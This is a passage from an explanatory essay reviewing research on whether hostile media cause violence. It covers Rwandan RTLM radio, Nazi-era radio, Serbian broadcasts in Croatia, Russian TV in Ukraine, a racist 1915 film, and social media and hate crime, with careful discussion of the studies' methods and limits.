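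Random errors also usually make an effect look smaller. If some villages with good predicted coverage had few listeners, and some with poor predicted coverage had many, the two groups become more alike and the estimate moves towards zero. The errors would create a false effect only if they were related to violence for some other reason. Danning suggests that something like this is possible, because a government resettlement programme had encouraged families to move to hillsides or valley bottoms, and their choice may have depended on the same terrain that the prediction software uses. That could distort the estimate, but he doesn't explain why it would make villages with good coverage look more violent than they were.

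The two sides also use different figures for radio ownership. Straus cites United Nations statistics, which he considers weak, showing that less than 10 percent of the population owned a radio in 1994. Danning cites the 1991 census, in which 34 percent of households had one. These figures conflict less than they seem to, because one counts people and the other counts households. If households averaged five people, a radio in every third household would mean about seven radios per hundred people. Danning also finds it suspicious that 34 percent of households owned a radio when only about 20 percent of the population could receive RTLM. But people who couldn't receive RTLM still had reason to own a radio, since Radio Rwanda reached most of the country.

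The accounts of the Mount Muhe transmitter are harder to reconcile. Yanagizawa-Drott gives its power as 1,000 watts, but the technician whose testimony Straus cites said it was less powerful than the 100-watt transmitter in Kigali. Over open ground, a transmitter with a tenth of the power reaches about a third as far. If the technician was right, Yanagizawa-Drott counts many villages as having reception when they didn't.

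Li, by contrast, writes that RTLM could be heard more or less nationwide from early 1994. Some of his informants may have heard its morning programmes on Radio Rwanda's frequencies. These open questions make the number of people who could receive RTLM less certain than Yanagizawa-Drott's precise map suggests.

### Does coverage help predict violence?

Danning also reanalysed the village data to test whether a village's RTLM coverage helps predict how many people the courts prosecuted there. He split the villages at random into four groups, fitted Yanagizawa-Drott's model to three and used it to predict prosecutions in the fourth, doing this four times so that each group was predicted once. He repeated the whole procedure with a hundred different random splits. He measured accuracy as the chance that the model correctly identifies which of two randomly chosen villages had more prosecutions,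 so guessing would score 0.5.

| Prosecutions | Accuracy with RTLM coverage | Accuracy without it |
|---|---|---|
| All violence | 0.644 | 0.645 |
| Militia violence | 0.637 | 0.637 |
| Individual violence | 0.641 | 0.635 |

None of the differences is statistically significant. Danning writes in his article that this reduces confidence in radio coverage as a cause of the violence, but he accepts that RTLM had some effect on particular killings. He goes further in *Research casts more doubt on the assumption that ‘hate speech’ causes violence*, a summary for FIRE, the free-speech group that then employed him. He argues there that if a model predicts violence just as well without radio reception, reception is unlikely to cause it.

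That reasoning fails for an effect as modest as the one in dispute. Yanagizawa-Drott's coefficient for all violence is about twice its standard error, and the square of that ratio is about 4. The sample has a little over 900 independent observations left after the model accounts for communes and other controls. Dividing 4 by 900 gives a rough estimate that radio coverage explains about half a percent of the variation in violence that the rest of the model leaves unexplained.

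A variable that explains so little will rarely change which of two villages the model ranks higher. Danning would therefore have found almost the same accuracy whether RTLM had the effect Yanagizawa-Drott reports or none. His test does count against the much stronger claim that RTLM was the main reason some villages were more violent than others in the same commune, because leaving out coverage should then have made the predictions noticeably worse.

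### Comparing communes

Nyseth Brehm (2017), in *Subnational Determinants of Killing in Rwanda*, compared the death tolls of 142 communes, which ranged from 100 to 55,000. According to Danning, she found no significant relationship between the number of people killed and RTLM coverage, either alone or combined with radio ownership. More people were killed near the centre of the country and where state officials met strong opposition. Death tolls were also higher in communes with low rates of marriage and formal employment, which she treats as signs of weak social cohesion.

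She also found more killing in communes with higher levels of education. This and Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that RTLM had less effect on educated populations can both be true, because educated communes could have had more violence overall while RTLM was responsible for less of it.

Nyseth Brehm's failure to find an effect of radio is weak evidence against Yanagizawa-Drott's estimate, which rests on differences between villages in the same commune. Averaging across each commune removes those differences. The remaining differences, between communes, depend heavily on distance from the transmitters, and Yanagizawa-Drott expects comparisons based on that distance to understate RTLM's effect. With only 142 communes, an effect of around 10 percent would also be hard to detect. But Nyseth Brehm studied deaths and Yanagizawa-Drott studied prosecutions, so RTLM may also have drawn in more participants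 without raising the number of deaths in proportion.

Danning's 2018 article appears to be the most recent published reanalysis of the village data. Neither he nor Nyseth Brehm has shown that the main estimate is wrong, but nobody has confirmed it with independent data on who listened.

### How far the findings agree

Straus rejects the idea that RTLM was the main cause of the genocide. He concludes that it prompted a limited number of attacks, spurred on some important local figures, helped elites to coordinate, and showed people that the hardliners were in control, and he calls the overall effect "marginal but real". He first published the full study as *What is the Relationship Between Hate Radio and Violence?* (2007). His conclusion was much the same when it reappeared as a book chapter under the same title in 2019, five years after Yanagizawa-Drott's paper.

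Nearly all of this is compatible with attributing a tenth of participation to RTLM. Yanagizawa-Drott says his results fit the interviews, because he thinks RTLM increased militia violence mostly through local leaders who recruited others face to face. A man recruited this way would tell an interviewer that someone he knew had brought him in, and he would appear in a study like McDoom's as a participant with many other participants around him.

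This explanation works less well for ordinary civilians. Without clear spillovers, most of them would need to have responded to broadcasts in their own village, and his evidence for that is weaker. The interviews are consistent with such an effect, since 15 percent of the prisoners said that radio had led them to take part. But that percentage can't confirm his estimate, because some of those prisoners might have joined in anyway, and other prisoners may have been influenced by radio without recognising it.

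The remaining difference is partly about what counts as marginal. Straus compares radio with the causes he considers most important: the civil war, a state that could mobilise people in every locality, and a long history of dividing Rwandans by ethnicity. Compared with these, radio's contribution of a tenth of participation is modest, though it amounts to about 51,000 people.

Straus also argues that the broadcasts mattered only in a wider context of violence. Good Authority's *Rhetoric and Violence in the Rwandan Genocide II* (2011), a short comment on an early draft of Yanagizawa-Drott's paper, points out that an estimate of radio's average effect can't disprove this. The villages being compared all went through the same war and coup, so the comparison can show how much RTLM added under those conditions, but not whether it would have led anyone to kill without them.

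## What did radio do against the Nazis, and then for them?

The Weimar government used radio against the Nazis until January 1933, and within a few weeks Hitler's government was using the same transmitters to support them, a reversal that did not happen in Rwanda. Adena and colleagues compare places with better and worse access to radio in both periods. They find that radio reduced the Nazi vote while the Nazis' opponents controlled it, and increased the vote once Hitler did. Under the dictatorship, radio also led more Germans to act against Jews, but it had the opposite effect in places with little history of anti-Semitism.

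### Two measures of exposure

Adena and colleagues use local radio subscription rates, which exist for 1931 to 1933, and predicted signal strength in every locality from 1928 to 1938. They predict signal strength much as Yanagizawa-Drott did for RTLM.

Subscriptions are a closer measure of actual listening, but people chose whether to subscribe. A town with many subscribers might have voted differently because it was richer than its neighbours or more interested in politics. Residents had no such control over signal strength, but, as in Rwanda, it is a less accurate measure of who listened.

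For the three parliamentary elections from 1930 to 1932, they follow the same places over time. In simplified form, the comparison is:

Nazi vote share = *β* × radio + place effect + election effect + error

The place effect removes everything about a town that stayed the same over these years, such as its main religion, and the election effect removes national swings. The coefficient *β* then shows that the Nazi vote grew more slowly where access to radio was growing faster, and the effect is statistically significant.

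This method can't remove influences that changed at the same time as radio. For example, if the Depression did less damage in towns where reception was improving, the difference would look like an effect of radio. Adena and colleagues therefore check whether radio also appears to affect outcomes from before 1929, when the programmes contained no political news. It doesn't, which suggests that the later effects came from the content of the broadcasts. They also calculate how strong the influence of unmeasured differences between places would have to be, relative to that of the measured ones, to explain the results, and consider an influence that strong unlikely.

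### Radio against the Nazis

In 1929 German nationalists pushed for a referendum on renouncing the Treaty of Versailles, Germany's peace settlement after the First World War. The government responded by starting its political broadcasts, and it kept both the Communists and the Nazis off the air. According to Adena and colleagues, these broadcasts reduced support for the referendum.

In September 1930 the Nazis won 18.2 percent of the vote, up from 2.6 percent in 1928. Adena and colleagues estimate that without radio they would have won 22.3 percent, so the broadcasts reduced their vote by nearly a fifth. Their main competitor, the Social Democratic Party, won 24.5 percent. If its vote had stayed the same, the Nazis would have trailed it by about two points instead of six. Adena and colleagues think this could have given the Nazis more say over the choice of chancellor as early as 1930.

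Radio also helped the incumbent president, Paul von Hindenburg, when Hitler ran against him in the spring of 1932. Hindenburg won the second round with 53 percent of the vote to Hitler's 36.7 percent.

But the broadcasts only slowed the Nazis, who were the largest party by July 1932. Hindenburg at first refused to make Hitler chancellor, and in November the Nazi vote fell to 33.1 percent. Hindenburg changed his mind in January 1933, after negotiations with a former chancellor, Franz von Papen, that aimed to constrain the Nazis. Hitler came to office with national radio against him, whatever Goebbels claimed later.

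### Did Hitler's speeches do what radio could not?

Hitler's public speeches are an obvious alternative explanation for the rise in the Nazi vote. The authorities feared them. After he spoke in Munich in February 1925, Bavaria banned him from speaking in public, and many other regional governments did the same. Attendance at Nazi meetings fell while the bans were in force. Bavaria lifted its ban in March 1927, and over the next six years Hitler made 455 public appearances, with a total attendance of at least 4.5 million.

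*Examining a Most Likely Case for Strong Campaign Effects* (Selb and Munzert, 2018) tested whether these appearances won votes. Selb and Munzert chose Hitler because his campaigns should show an effect if campaigning can change how large numbers of people vote. He had a reputation as an exceptional speaker, used loudspeakers and aircraft before his rivals did, and campaigned far more than any of them.

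Hitler tended to speak where there were many voters, and from 1932 also near airfields. A simple comparison of places he visited with places he didn't would not separate the effect of a speech from the reasons for choosing the venue. Selb and Munzert therefore estimated how likely each of 1,000 counties and cities was to receive a visit, based on the size of the electorate, the previous Nazi vote, how close the Nazis were to winning or losing a seat, local party membership, the distance to an airfield, earlier visits by Hitler and speeches by Goebbels. They then paired each place Hitler visited with a similarly likely place he didn't visit, leaving out places without a good match, and compared how the Nazi vote changed in the two from one election to the next.

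A place counted as visited if its centre lay within 10 kilometres of a speech. Unvisited places less than 20 kilometres from a speech couldn't serve as comparisons, because people there might have travelled to hear Hitler or heard about the speech from others.

Most of the estimated effects are smaller than one percent of eligible voters in either direction, and hardly any differ significantly from zero. The estimate for July 1932, when the Nazis made their largest gains, is negative. Neither the number of speeches in a place nor the size of the audience, which ranged from 400 to about 100,000, made a clear difference.

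One of the few clear effects of Hitler's campaign visits looks more like intimidation than persuasion. In the 1930 election, turnout was 2.4 percentage points lower in the places he had visited. The Communists seem to have lost votes as a result, while the Nazis' share of eligible voters didn't change. Selb and Munzert point out that Nazi violence often accompanied campaign events at the time and could have kept opponents at home.

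The speeches did win votes in the presidential run-off of April 1932. Hindenburg had limited the campaign to six days and did not campaign himself, while Hitler hired a plane and made 21 appearances around the country. IFLScience, a popular science website, reports an effect of one to two percentage points in areas where Hitler held rallies. He still lost by 16 points. The result fits other research finding that campaign effects fade quickly, although Selb and Munzert found no consistent sign of fading when they looked separately at speeches made in the last weeks before the other elections.

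Their method measures only local effects. If newspaper reports of Hitler's speeches won votes nationwide, the Nazi vote would have risen in both visited and unvisited places, and the comparison would not show it. Selb and Munzert think this effect was small, because most public media were hostile to Hitler and the Nazis' own national newspaper sold few copies. That argument is reasonable for the elections up to 1932, but not for March 1933, when radio carried Hitler's voice into places he never visited.

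Selb and Munzert also caution that the speeches may have brought in money and members, or made the party look energetic, even if they changed few votes nearby. They think people who explain the Nazis' success mainly by Hitler's oratory overlook mass unemployment, weak support for democracy and voters' detachment from the established parties.

### Five weeks of Nazi radio

Hitler controlled the radio for only five weeks before the election of 5 March 1933, in which the Nazis won 43.9 percent of the vote. Their gain since November was larger in places with radio. Adena and colleagues estimate that if someone had switched off all radio in January, the Nazis would have won 41.0 percent. The difference of 2.9 points is about a quarter of what they gained between the two elections. Other outcomes also changed after January 1933:

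| Outcome | Effect of radio before Hitler controlled it | Effect of radio afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Nazi vote | 4.1 points lower in September 1930 | 2.9 points higher in March 1933 |
| Nazi Party membership | No effect | Higher in 1933 |
| Discrimination against Jews | Lower in 1928–1932, but the estimates are imprecise | Higher in 1933–1934 |

This reversal is the German study's strongest evidence that radio affected the vote. Towns with good reception may have differed from other towns in ways that affected their politics, but most such differences would have pushed the Nazi vote in the same direction throughout. A difference could explain the results without the broadcasts only if it reduced the Nazi vote until the end of 1932 and raised it a few weeks later.

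Nazi repression could account for some of the 2.9 points if it was harsher in places with radio. It grew sharply in those weeks. After a fire at the parliament building in February, the government suspended most civil liberties and arrested the Communist leaders. Nazis also attacked Social Democratic meetings.

Radio may have helped the Nazis in March partly because anti-Nazi programmes had ended. Some voters who had heard these programmes for years may then have moved to the Nazis for the same reasons that had already won over voters elsewhere. The election results don't show how much of radio's effect came from the new Nazi propaganda and how much from the end of the anti-Nazi programmes.

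However, Adena and colleagues note that the Nazi radio campaign was aimed mainly at poor workers with little education, who seldom owned a set. An effect of almost three points in five weeks is considerable for a campaign that many of its intended listeners could not hear at home.

Radio probably had less effect on who governed Germany. Hitler was already chancellor, and with 41.0 percent the Nazis would still have been the largest party. Even with 43.9 percent, they had no majority of their own, and later that month they needed other parties' votes to pass the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament.

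The rise in party membership is harder to interpret than the vote. In 1933 the Nazis went from opposing the government to running it, and by the summer they had banned every other party. Radio could have increased membership by convincing listeners that the Nazis were right, or that they were there to stay and membership would be useful.

### Letters and deportations

Germany held three more parliamentary elections before the war, but results under a dictatorship are weak evidence of what voters thought. So for these years Adena and colleagues use evidence of how ordinary Germans treated Jews. They count open anti-Semitic letters to *Der Stürmer* from 1935 to 1938, and the Jews the authorities deported to concentration camps before 1942. They also have data on the pogroms of November 1938.

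They find that, on average across Germany, exposure to Nazi radio increased the number of letters and deportations, which measure different things.

People chose to write to *Der Stürmer*, so their letters are good evidence that some had become more hostile to Jews, or more willing to express their hostility in public. But a few enthusiasts could have written many of the letters, and the count doesn't measure hostility among neighbours who never wrote.

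Deportations did far more harm, but they are a less direct measure of what ordinary people did, because the data don't include the denunciations that usually preceded them. The number of people deported from a town also depended on how many Jews still lived there and how readily the police acted on reports. If radio led to more deportations, it probably did so by encouraging denunciations, but the broadcasts could also have made officials more zealous.

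### Where the propaganda backfired

The average effects varied sharply by place. Nazi radio increased deportations and denunciation letters the most where anti-Semitism had a long history, and reduced both where it didn't.

No opinion polls exist from before the Nazi period, so Adena and colleagues use two other measures of how hostile a place had been to Jews. The first, taken from research by the economists Nico Voigtländer and Hans-Joachim Voth, is whether its inhabitants attacked Jews during the Black Death, the plague of 1348 to 1350. This can indicate attitudes in the 1930s only if hostility persisted in the same towns for almost six hundred years. The second is the share of the vote that an extreme nationalist party won in 1924, when the Nazi Party itself wasn't running.

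Propaganda backfired in places that had a sizeable Jewish community but no history of anti-Semitism. People there could have persecuted Jews and apparently hadn't. The absence of a medieval pogrom doesn't by itself show that a town was tolerant, because the town may have had no Jews to attack.

Propaganda also worked better where land had been unequally distributed in 1895. Adena and colleagues treat that inequality as a sign of popular discontent, which suggests that economic grievances as well as old prejudices could make people receptive.

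They explain the backfire by what listeners already believed. Someone who had lived peacefully alongside Jews had reason to doubt what the radio said about them. Such a listener might conclude that the regime was worse than it had seemed, and become less willing to cooperate with it in other ways. Some might even have hidden Jews.

This explanation is plausible but less secure than the finding that radio had different effects in different places. Comparing places with good and bad reception can show what radio did within each group of towns, but not whether anti-Semitism was the reason the groups reacted differently, because towns with a medieval pogrom may also have differed in their economy, religion or local government. The same problem affects Yanagizawa-Drott's finding that RTLM had less effect where Hutu were better educated. Black Death pogroms and 1924 election results show the same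 pattern, which supports the explanation because a coincidence in one measure would be unlikely to appear in the other.

Nazi radio made people more likely to act on hostility to Jews where that hostility already existed, but it backfired where listeners had little prior hostility. Even with state backing and no domestic competition, it could not make every audience hostile to Jews.

Schools may have had a more lasting influence than radio. Selb and Munzert contrast the weak effect of Hitler's speeches with growing evidence that propaganda under the dictatorship had strong and long-lasting effects. They cite work by Adena and colleagues and a 2015 study by Voigtländer and Voth on Nazi schooling and lasting anti-Semitism. The schooling research is more relevant to indoctrination as a whole than to radio. Children had to attend Nazi schools for years, and many heard the same ideas at home,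 in youth organisations and on the radio.

### Why these results don't measure the killing

Comparing places with good and bad radio reception works for Rwanda, where many killers attacked people in or near their own villages, but not for the Holocaust, which the German state organised. SS, police and army units did much of the killing in occupied eastern Europe, far from the towns where their members had listened to the radio. A unit could include men from both kinds of place, and its commanders decided where it went and whom it killed. Differences in reception between German towns therefore can't explain why more people died in one part of Poland or the Soviet Union than in another.

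Adena and colleagues don't test whether killers who grew up with good radio reception volunteered more often or refused less often. Another study might do so by tracing the men back to their home towns.

Denunciations are the effect most directly connected to the killing, because they delivered people to a regime that went on to murder Jews on a vast scale. But the regime found most of its victims in other ways, as they mostly lived outside Germany and had never had German neighbours to report them. Radio may have contributed to their deaths less directly, by keeping the regime popular at home or making Germans less likely to object to what it did. The effects on votes, membership and denunciations make this plausible, but they can't be used to estimate how many people died because of the broadcasts.

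## Do other cases show the same effect, from Serbian radio to Facebook?

Several other studies find that hostile media led to violence or changed how people voted, but none measures participation in mass killing. The most detailed comes from Croatia, where Serbian radio made Croats more hostile to Serbs, although its programmes were meant for Serbs.

### Serbian radio in Croatian villages

Croats and Serbs fought from 1991 to 1995, as Yugoslavia broke up. The war killed about 20,000 people, most of them civilians. Serb forces occupied the part of Croatia nearest to Serbia until the war ended. Serbia's public broadcaster, Radio-Television of Serbia (RTS), supported the wartime president, Slobodan Milošević. After he fell in 2000, its radio stations still had the official task of strengthening Serbian national identity. About 9 percent of their coverage dealt with neighbouring countries, mainly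 with the war and war crimes.

Serbian radio reaches some Croatian villages and not others. Croats understand the programmes easily, because spoken Serbian and Croatian differ about as much as British and American English. *Cross-Border Media and Nationalism* (DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues, 2011) used these differences in reception to test whether the broadcasts affected Croats.

They visited 139 villages near the border in 2009 and 2010, switched on a portable radio in the centre of each, and noted whether they could hear an RTS station clearly enough to listen to. They could hear one that clearly in only 16 villages. They also calculated signal strength from the terrain and the transmitters, much as Yanagizawa-Drott did for RTLM. With both measures, they compared villages in the same county, controlling for distance to Serbia, population, age, education, the share of residents disabled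 by the war, and other factors.

Researchers studying Serbian radio could ask people whether they listened, unlike those who studied Rwanda. In the winter of 2010–11 they questioned 70 people on the streets of nine villages. In villages with reception, 26 percent said they never listened to Serbian radio, compared with 62 percent in villages without it. So more than a third of respondents in villages "without reception" listened at least sometimes, perhaps in cars, at friends' houses or on better receivers.

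People in Croatia seem to have listened to Serbian radio mainly for the music, as people did with RTLM in its early months. Croatia restricted the music of some popular singers from the Yugoslav period, and those who listened to Serbian radio were more likely to say they liked Serbian artists. They also heard the political programmes.

### Votes and graffiti

DellaVigna and colleagues measured nationalism mainly by votes for the Croatian Party of Rights and two small offshoots. The party wanted a "Great Croatia" for Croats only, and in the 1990s it had its own paramilitary unit. The researchers also checked each village centre for anti-Serb graffiti, such as "Kill a Serb", and found some in 36 villages. The table gives the estimated effect, in percentage points, of being able to receive an RTS station, with ranges calculated from the published standard errors.

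| Outcome | Average | Effect of reception | 95 percent range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extreme nationalist vote, 2007 | 7.0% | +2.6 | 1.0 to 4.2 |
| Extreme nationalist vote, 2011 | 5.2% | +2.4 | 0.8 to 4.0 |
| Extreme nationalist vote, 2003 | 7.2% | −0.6 | −2.2 to 1.0 |
| Moderate nationalist vote, 2007 | 36.2% | −4.1 | −8.8 to 0.6 |
| Social Democratic vote, 2007 | 25.1% | +0.9 | −2.0 to 3.8 |
| Village has anti-Serb graffiti | 26% | +36 | 5 to 68 |

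Some voters apparently left the moderate nationalists for the extremists. The Social Democrats, the large party least hostile to Serbia, may also have gained votes, but only the estimates based on signal strength show this clearly. If the party did gain, the broadcasts made Croatian voters more divided as well as more nationalist.

The effect may have been missing in 2003 because engineers were still repairing transmitters damaged in the war and many refugees had not yet come home. The effect on graffiti is large but very imprecise. It shows that the hostility was not limited to voting, but graffiti by one person is enough for a village to be counted.

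To find out how many listeners changed their vote, DellaVigna and colleagues calculated a persuasion rate. This is the share of listeners who voted for extreme nationalists because of the radio, out of all those who would not have done so otherwise:

persuasion rate = (increase in vote share × turnout) / (increase in listening × share not already voting for extreme nationalists)

The persuasion rate is about 5 percent, or about 3 percent when calculated from signal strength. Reception raised the extreme nationalist vote by 2.6 points. Because 56 percent of eligible voters turned out, that is about 1.5 percent of all eligible voters. Adjusted for age, education and similar differences, reception also raised the share of people who listened by 31 points. About 94 percent of people were not already extreme nationalist voters. Dividing 1.5 by 31, and then by 0.94, gives the 5 percent figure.

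Both figures are at the low end of what researchers have found for other media. They are also rough, because the estimated increase in listening comes from a survey of only 70 people. That survey's margin of error alone allows a persuasion rate anywhere from 3 to 20 percent. If the central estimates are right, the radio changed few people's votes, but enough to matter to parties with so little support.

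### How secure is the Croatian result?

Villages that received Serbian radio were similar to the others in most measured ways, but more people in their areas had higher education. Controlling for these differences hardly changes the estimate. DellaVigna and colleagues also tested Hungarian radio, which few Croats understand. It had no detectable effect on the nationalist vote, and when they measured reception by signal strength, the estimate was precise enough to rule out an effect as large as Serbian radio's. This makes it unlikely that villages with good radio reception were simply more nationalist to begin with.

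The result is weakest in the test closest to Yanagizawa-Drott's method. DellaVigna and colleagues controlled for how strong the signal in each village would be if nothing stood between it and the transmitter, which left only the differences in signal caused by terrain. The effect of reception measured with the portable radio then fell from 2.6 points to 0.8 and was no longer statistically significant. The effect of calculated signal strength fell by about a third but remained significant. Part of the original estimate may therefore reflect other differences between villages near the transmitters and those farther away.

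### Why Croats reacted

RTS broadcast to Serbs in Serbia. DellaVigna and colleagues think its effect on Croats was unintended, because a broadcaster that wanted to reach Croats would have put its transmitters closer to the border. The Croats who listened in these villages were the target of its hostility, and in a backlash they voted for the parties most hostile to Serbs. They were not obeying the radio, and they could not learn from a Serbian station what the Croatian authorities would reward or punish.

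The Croatian result therefore can't come from the broadcaster's authority, one of the two popular explanations of RTLM's influence, and it points to attitude change. In another version of the study, DellaVigna, Enikolopov and colleagues (2012) suggest that the broadcasts reminded Croats of the war or made them expect a new one. Croats may also have thought that the radio was inciting the Serbs who still lived among them. RTLM's announcers tried to create a similar fear by telling Hutu that Tutsi were about to attack, but they had to describe the enemy's intentions themselves, while Croats near the border could hear the other side directly.

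A laboratory experiment supports this interpretation. In December 2010, 80 Croatian students in Vukovar, a city that Serbs had occupied during the war, listened to fifteen and a half minutes of recorded radio. Everyone heard the same two news items from a Croatian station, but the third news item and two songs differed by group. One group heard more Croatian radio. Another heard B92, a private Serbian station that was neutral towards Croats, and the last heard RTS. One of the RTS songs was about a Serbian paramilitary commander accused of war crimes in Croatia.

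Afterwards, students who had heard RTS felt colder towards Serbs than those who had heard only Croatian radio, and were less willing to work with them. B92 had a weaker effect overall, but about the same effect as RTS on two of the five questions about Serbs. Neither recording changed attitudes towards Bosnians, Hungarians or Rusyns, another local minority. DellaVigna and colleagues conclude that Serbian nationalism in the programmes provoked the students more than the reminder that their former enemy lived across the border.

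The experiment can't show whether the news or the songs had this effect, and the song about the commander may account for much of it. Each group also sat in its own classroom, so any other difference between the rooms would look like an effect of the radio. The students answered within minutes of listening, so the experiment didn't measure how long the hostility lasted. Their support for extreme nationalist parties rose only slightly, and the increase was not statistically significant.

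Voting for a small party is also legal, secret and free of risk. The Croatian study is good evidence that hostile broadcasts can make people more hostile without any order or threat, but it doesn't show that this hostility would lead anyone to kill.

### Russian television in Ukraine

Many Ukrainians near the Russian border already sympathised with Russia when Russian television covered the 2014 crisis. Peisakhin and Rozenas compare settlements there that received a good Russian analogue signal with neighbouring settlements that received none (*Electoral Effects of Biased Media*, 2018). They study the 2014 presidential and parliamentary elections, held after President Yanukovych had abandoned office and Russia had annexed Crimea, as Russian-backed separatists were starting a war in the east.

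Russian television won over voters in places that had supported pro-Russian candidates before. Voters who had been hostile to Russia either didn't react or turned further against it. Because the border area had long leaned towards Russia, the broadcasts increased the pro-Russian vote overall. The same programmes might have reduced that vote in a part of Ukraine where most people distrusted Russia.

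Peisakhin and Rozenas also surveyed individuals and found that the broadcasts changed attitudes. Election results alone could not establish this, because the pro-Russian vote could also have risen if the programmes had only brought people who already agreed with them to the polls.

The Ukrainian study thus found that the same broadcasts persuaded some people and backfired with others. The German radio study similarly found that propaganda backfired in towns with little history of anti-Semitism. But the researchers studying Ukraine measured votes and opinions, and did not test whether people who watched Russian television were more likely to join the separatists, so their study can't show whether the broadcasts drew anyone into the fighting.

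### A film and racial violence in the United States

*The Birth of a Nation*, released in 1915, was the first American blockbuster. It gave a fictional account of the founding of the white supremacist Ku Klux Klan and portrayed Black Americans through racist stereotypes. A road show took the film from county to county for five years. Ang (2023) finds that lynchings and race riots rose sharply in a county when the film arrived.

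Harvard Kennedy School reports, in an article based on an earlier draft of Ang's research, that road show counties were five times more likely to have a lynching or race riot after the film arrived, and three times more likely to have a Klan chapter. Lynchings and riots were rare in any one county in any one month, so a fivefold increase in risk could still mean a small number of additional attacks.

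The timing of the violence is the main evidence that the film caused it. A county's history of racism or poverty can't easily explain why attacks increased in the months when the film happened to arrive. But a big public event could also lead to violence in other ways, such as by drawing crowds or provoking protests, and timing alone can't separate these effects from the effect of the film's story.

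The Klan result faces a different problem, because the road show's organisers may have preferred places where audiences would welcome the film. Ang therefore predicts the route from where theatres stood before the film came out, and finds that the road show increased local support for the Klan in the 1920s. This method works only if people in counties with theatres weren't more likely to join the Klan for other reasons, such as living in larger towns. He also finds more hate crimes and hate groups in road show counties a century later, but that is harder to attribute to the film because so much else changed in between.

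Kaestner (2023), in *A Critique of "The Birth of a Nation"*, challenges Ang's work by re-examining its results on the violence after screenings, the Klan chapters and the hate groups of this century. Ang's findings are therefore less settled than their publication in a leading economics journal might suggest.

In *Reconciliation Narratives*, Esposito, Rotesi and colleagues (2023) find that screenings of the film also made public language more patriotic and less divisive, increased enlistment in the army, and brought the former enemies of the Civil War closer together culturally. The film spread a racist account of the war that white people in both North and South could accept, and the researchers link it to greater discrimination against Black Americans as well as to national reunification. These results are compatible with the findings on incitement, because a story can unite one group by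 giving it a common enemy. A fall in divisive language therefore doesn't mean that everyone is safer.

If Ang's estimate holds, *The Birth of a Nation* shows that entertainment can increase violence without a state directing it. But the authorities seldom punished people who lynched Black Americans in this period, so attackers could expect to go unpunished.

### Social media and hate crime

Müller and Schwarz (2021), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied more than 3,000 attacks on refugees in Germany between 2015 and 2017. They measured anti-refugee sentiment on Facebook each week by counting posts about refugees on the page of Alternative for Germany, a far-right party. In weeks with many such posts, attacks increased more in towns where more people used Facebook.

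An event in the news could have caused both the posts and the attacks. Müller and Schwarz therefore looked at periods when Facebook or the local internet stopped working. The news continued during these outages, but the link between posts and attacks largely disappeared. This is strong evidence that Facebook contributed to the violence, but it doesn't show how, because an outage stops people from reading hostile posts and also from arranging an attack online or seeing that others approve of one.

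*Social Media and Xenophobia* (Bursztyn, Egorov and colleagues, 2019) separates these possibilities somewhat better by studying VKontakte, a Russian network similar to Facebook. The network spread earliest in cities that happened to be the home towns of people who had attended the same university as its founder. The researchers used this accident to compare cities where many people used VKontakte with cities where few did.

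Wider use of VKontakte led to more ethnic hate crime, but only in cities where nationalists had been popular before the network existed. The effect was larger for crimes with several attackers, as one would expect if the network helped them find each other. In a survey experiment, Bursztyn and colleagues also found that social media had made young and less educated people more xenophobic. The network therefore seems to have contributed to hate crime both by changing attitudes and by helping attackers coordinate.

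Ruben Enikolopov worked on the Russian and Croatian studies and the study of German radio, so they are less independent than they appear. This is no reason to reject them, since they use different data from different countries, but a mistaken assumption could affect more than one.

### Myanmar and Ethiopia

Myanmar is the case most like Rwanda. Starting in August 2017, its army killed thousands of people from the Rohingya, a Muslim minority, and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in 2018 that Facebook had been useful to people spreading hatred in a country where, for most users, Facebook was the internet. The mission also called for an independent examination of how far posts and messages had led to violence.

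Facebook commissioned its own review from the consultancy Business for Social Responsibility, which concluded that Facebook had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. Facebook accepted this conclusion.

Neither report estimates how much violence Facebook caused. The investigators gathered posts and testimony but did not compare places with heavier and lighter Facebook use. Even that comparison would miss any effect on the army, which carried out the largest operations, just as comparisons of German towns can't measure radio's part in the Holocaust.

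The evidence from Ethiopia also concerns particular cases. During the 2020 to 2022 war between the federal government and forces from the Tigray region, attackers shot dead Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, outside his home. In the weeks before, Facebook posts had named him and made accusations against him. Amnesty International concluded in 2023 that Meta, Facebook's parent company, had contributed to abuses against Tigrayans. The professor's son sued Meta in Kenya, and in April 2025 the High Court there ruled that it could hear the case. The ruling did not decide whether the posts led to the professor's death.

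Like the RTLM broadcasts that named victims, such posts may explain individual deaths, but not how many people they drew into the violence.

### Earlier hostility and the scale of the violence

In Russia, Ukraine and Nazi Germany, media had the greatest effect on people and places already inclined towards the message. In the Croatian study, however, the effect was smaller in villages that had played an important part in the war and in villages where it had disabled more people. DellaVigna and colleagues suggest that memories of the war had already made these villages so nationalist that the radio could add little.

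If they are right, hostile media may matter most where hostility is widespread but many people have not yet acted on it. Only 16 villages received the signal, so this is tentative and needs testing elsewhere. Still, it suggests that propaganda doesn't necessarily have more influence where people were more hostile beforehand.

The violence in these studies was also far smaller in scale than in Rwanda. Germany, with about 82 million people, had 3,000 attacks on refugees over two years, or roughly 4 for every 100,000 inhabitants. In the average Rwandan village in Yanagizawa-Drott's study, the courts prosecuted about 8,000 people for every 100,000 inhabitants, for violence that mostly took place within a few months. Attacks and prosecutions are different units, and many attacks go unreported. But even if nine out of ten attacks in Germany went uncounted, the Rwandan rate would still be about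 200 times higher.

The findings about hate crime are hard to apply to mass atrocity because someone who attacked a refugee hostel in Germany broke the law and risked prison, whereas in Rwanda the authorities organised the killing. When a state backs the violence, hostile media might have a much greater effect, because many more people would be ready to act, or a smaller one, because officials and militias would recruit the same people anyway. None of these studies covered the same medium both with and without state backing, so they can't show which is more likely.

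## Can radio also reduce violence?

Researchers can't ethically assign villages at random to hear calls for murder, but they can assign them a programme that aims to reduce hostility. One such trial took place in Rwanda ten years after the genocide. Listeners became more willing to disagree openly and to accept marriage between groups, although their beliefs about violence hardly changed. Two other studies compare places with good and bad reception. One finds that ethnicity matters less in Rwandan villages that receive government radio. The other finds that broadcasts in central Africa led fighters to leave a rebel group and saved lives. All three studies are evidence that radio can also move people away from violence.

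### A soap opera about two villages

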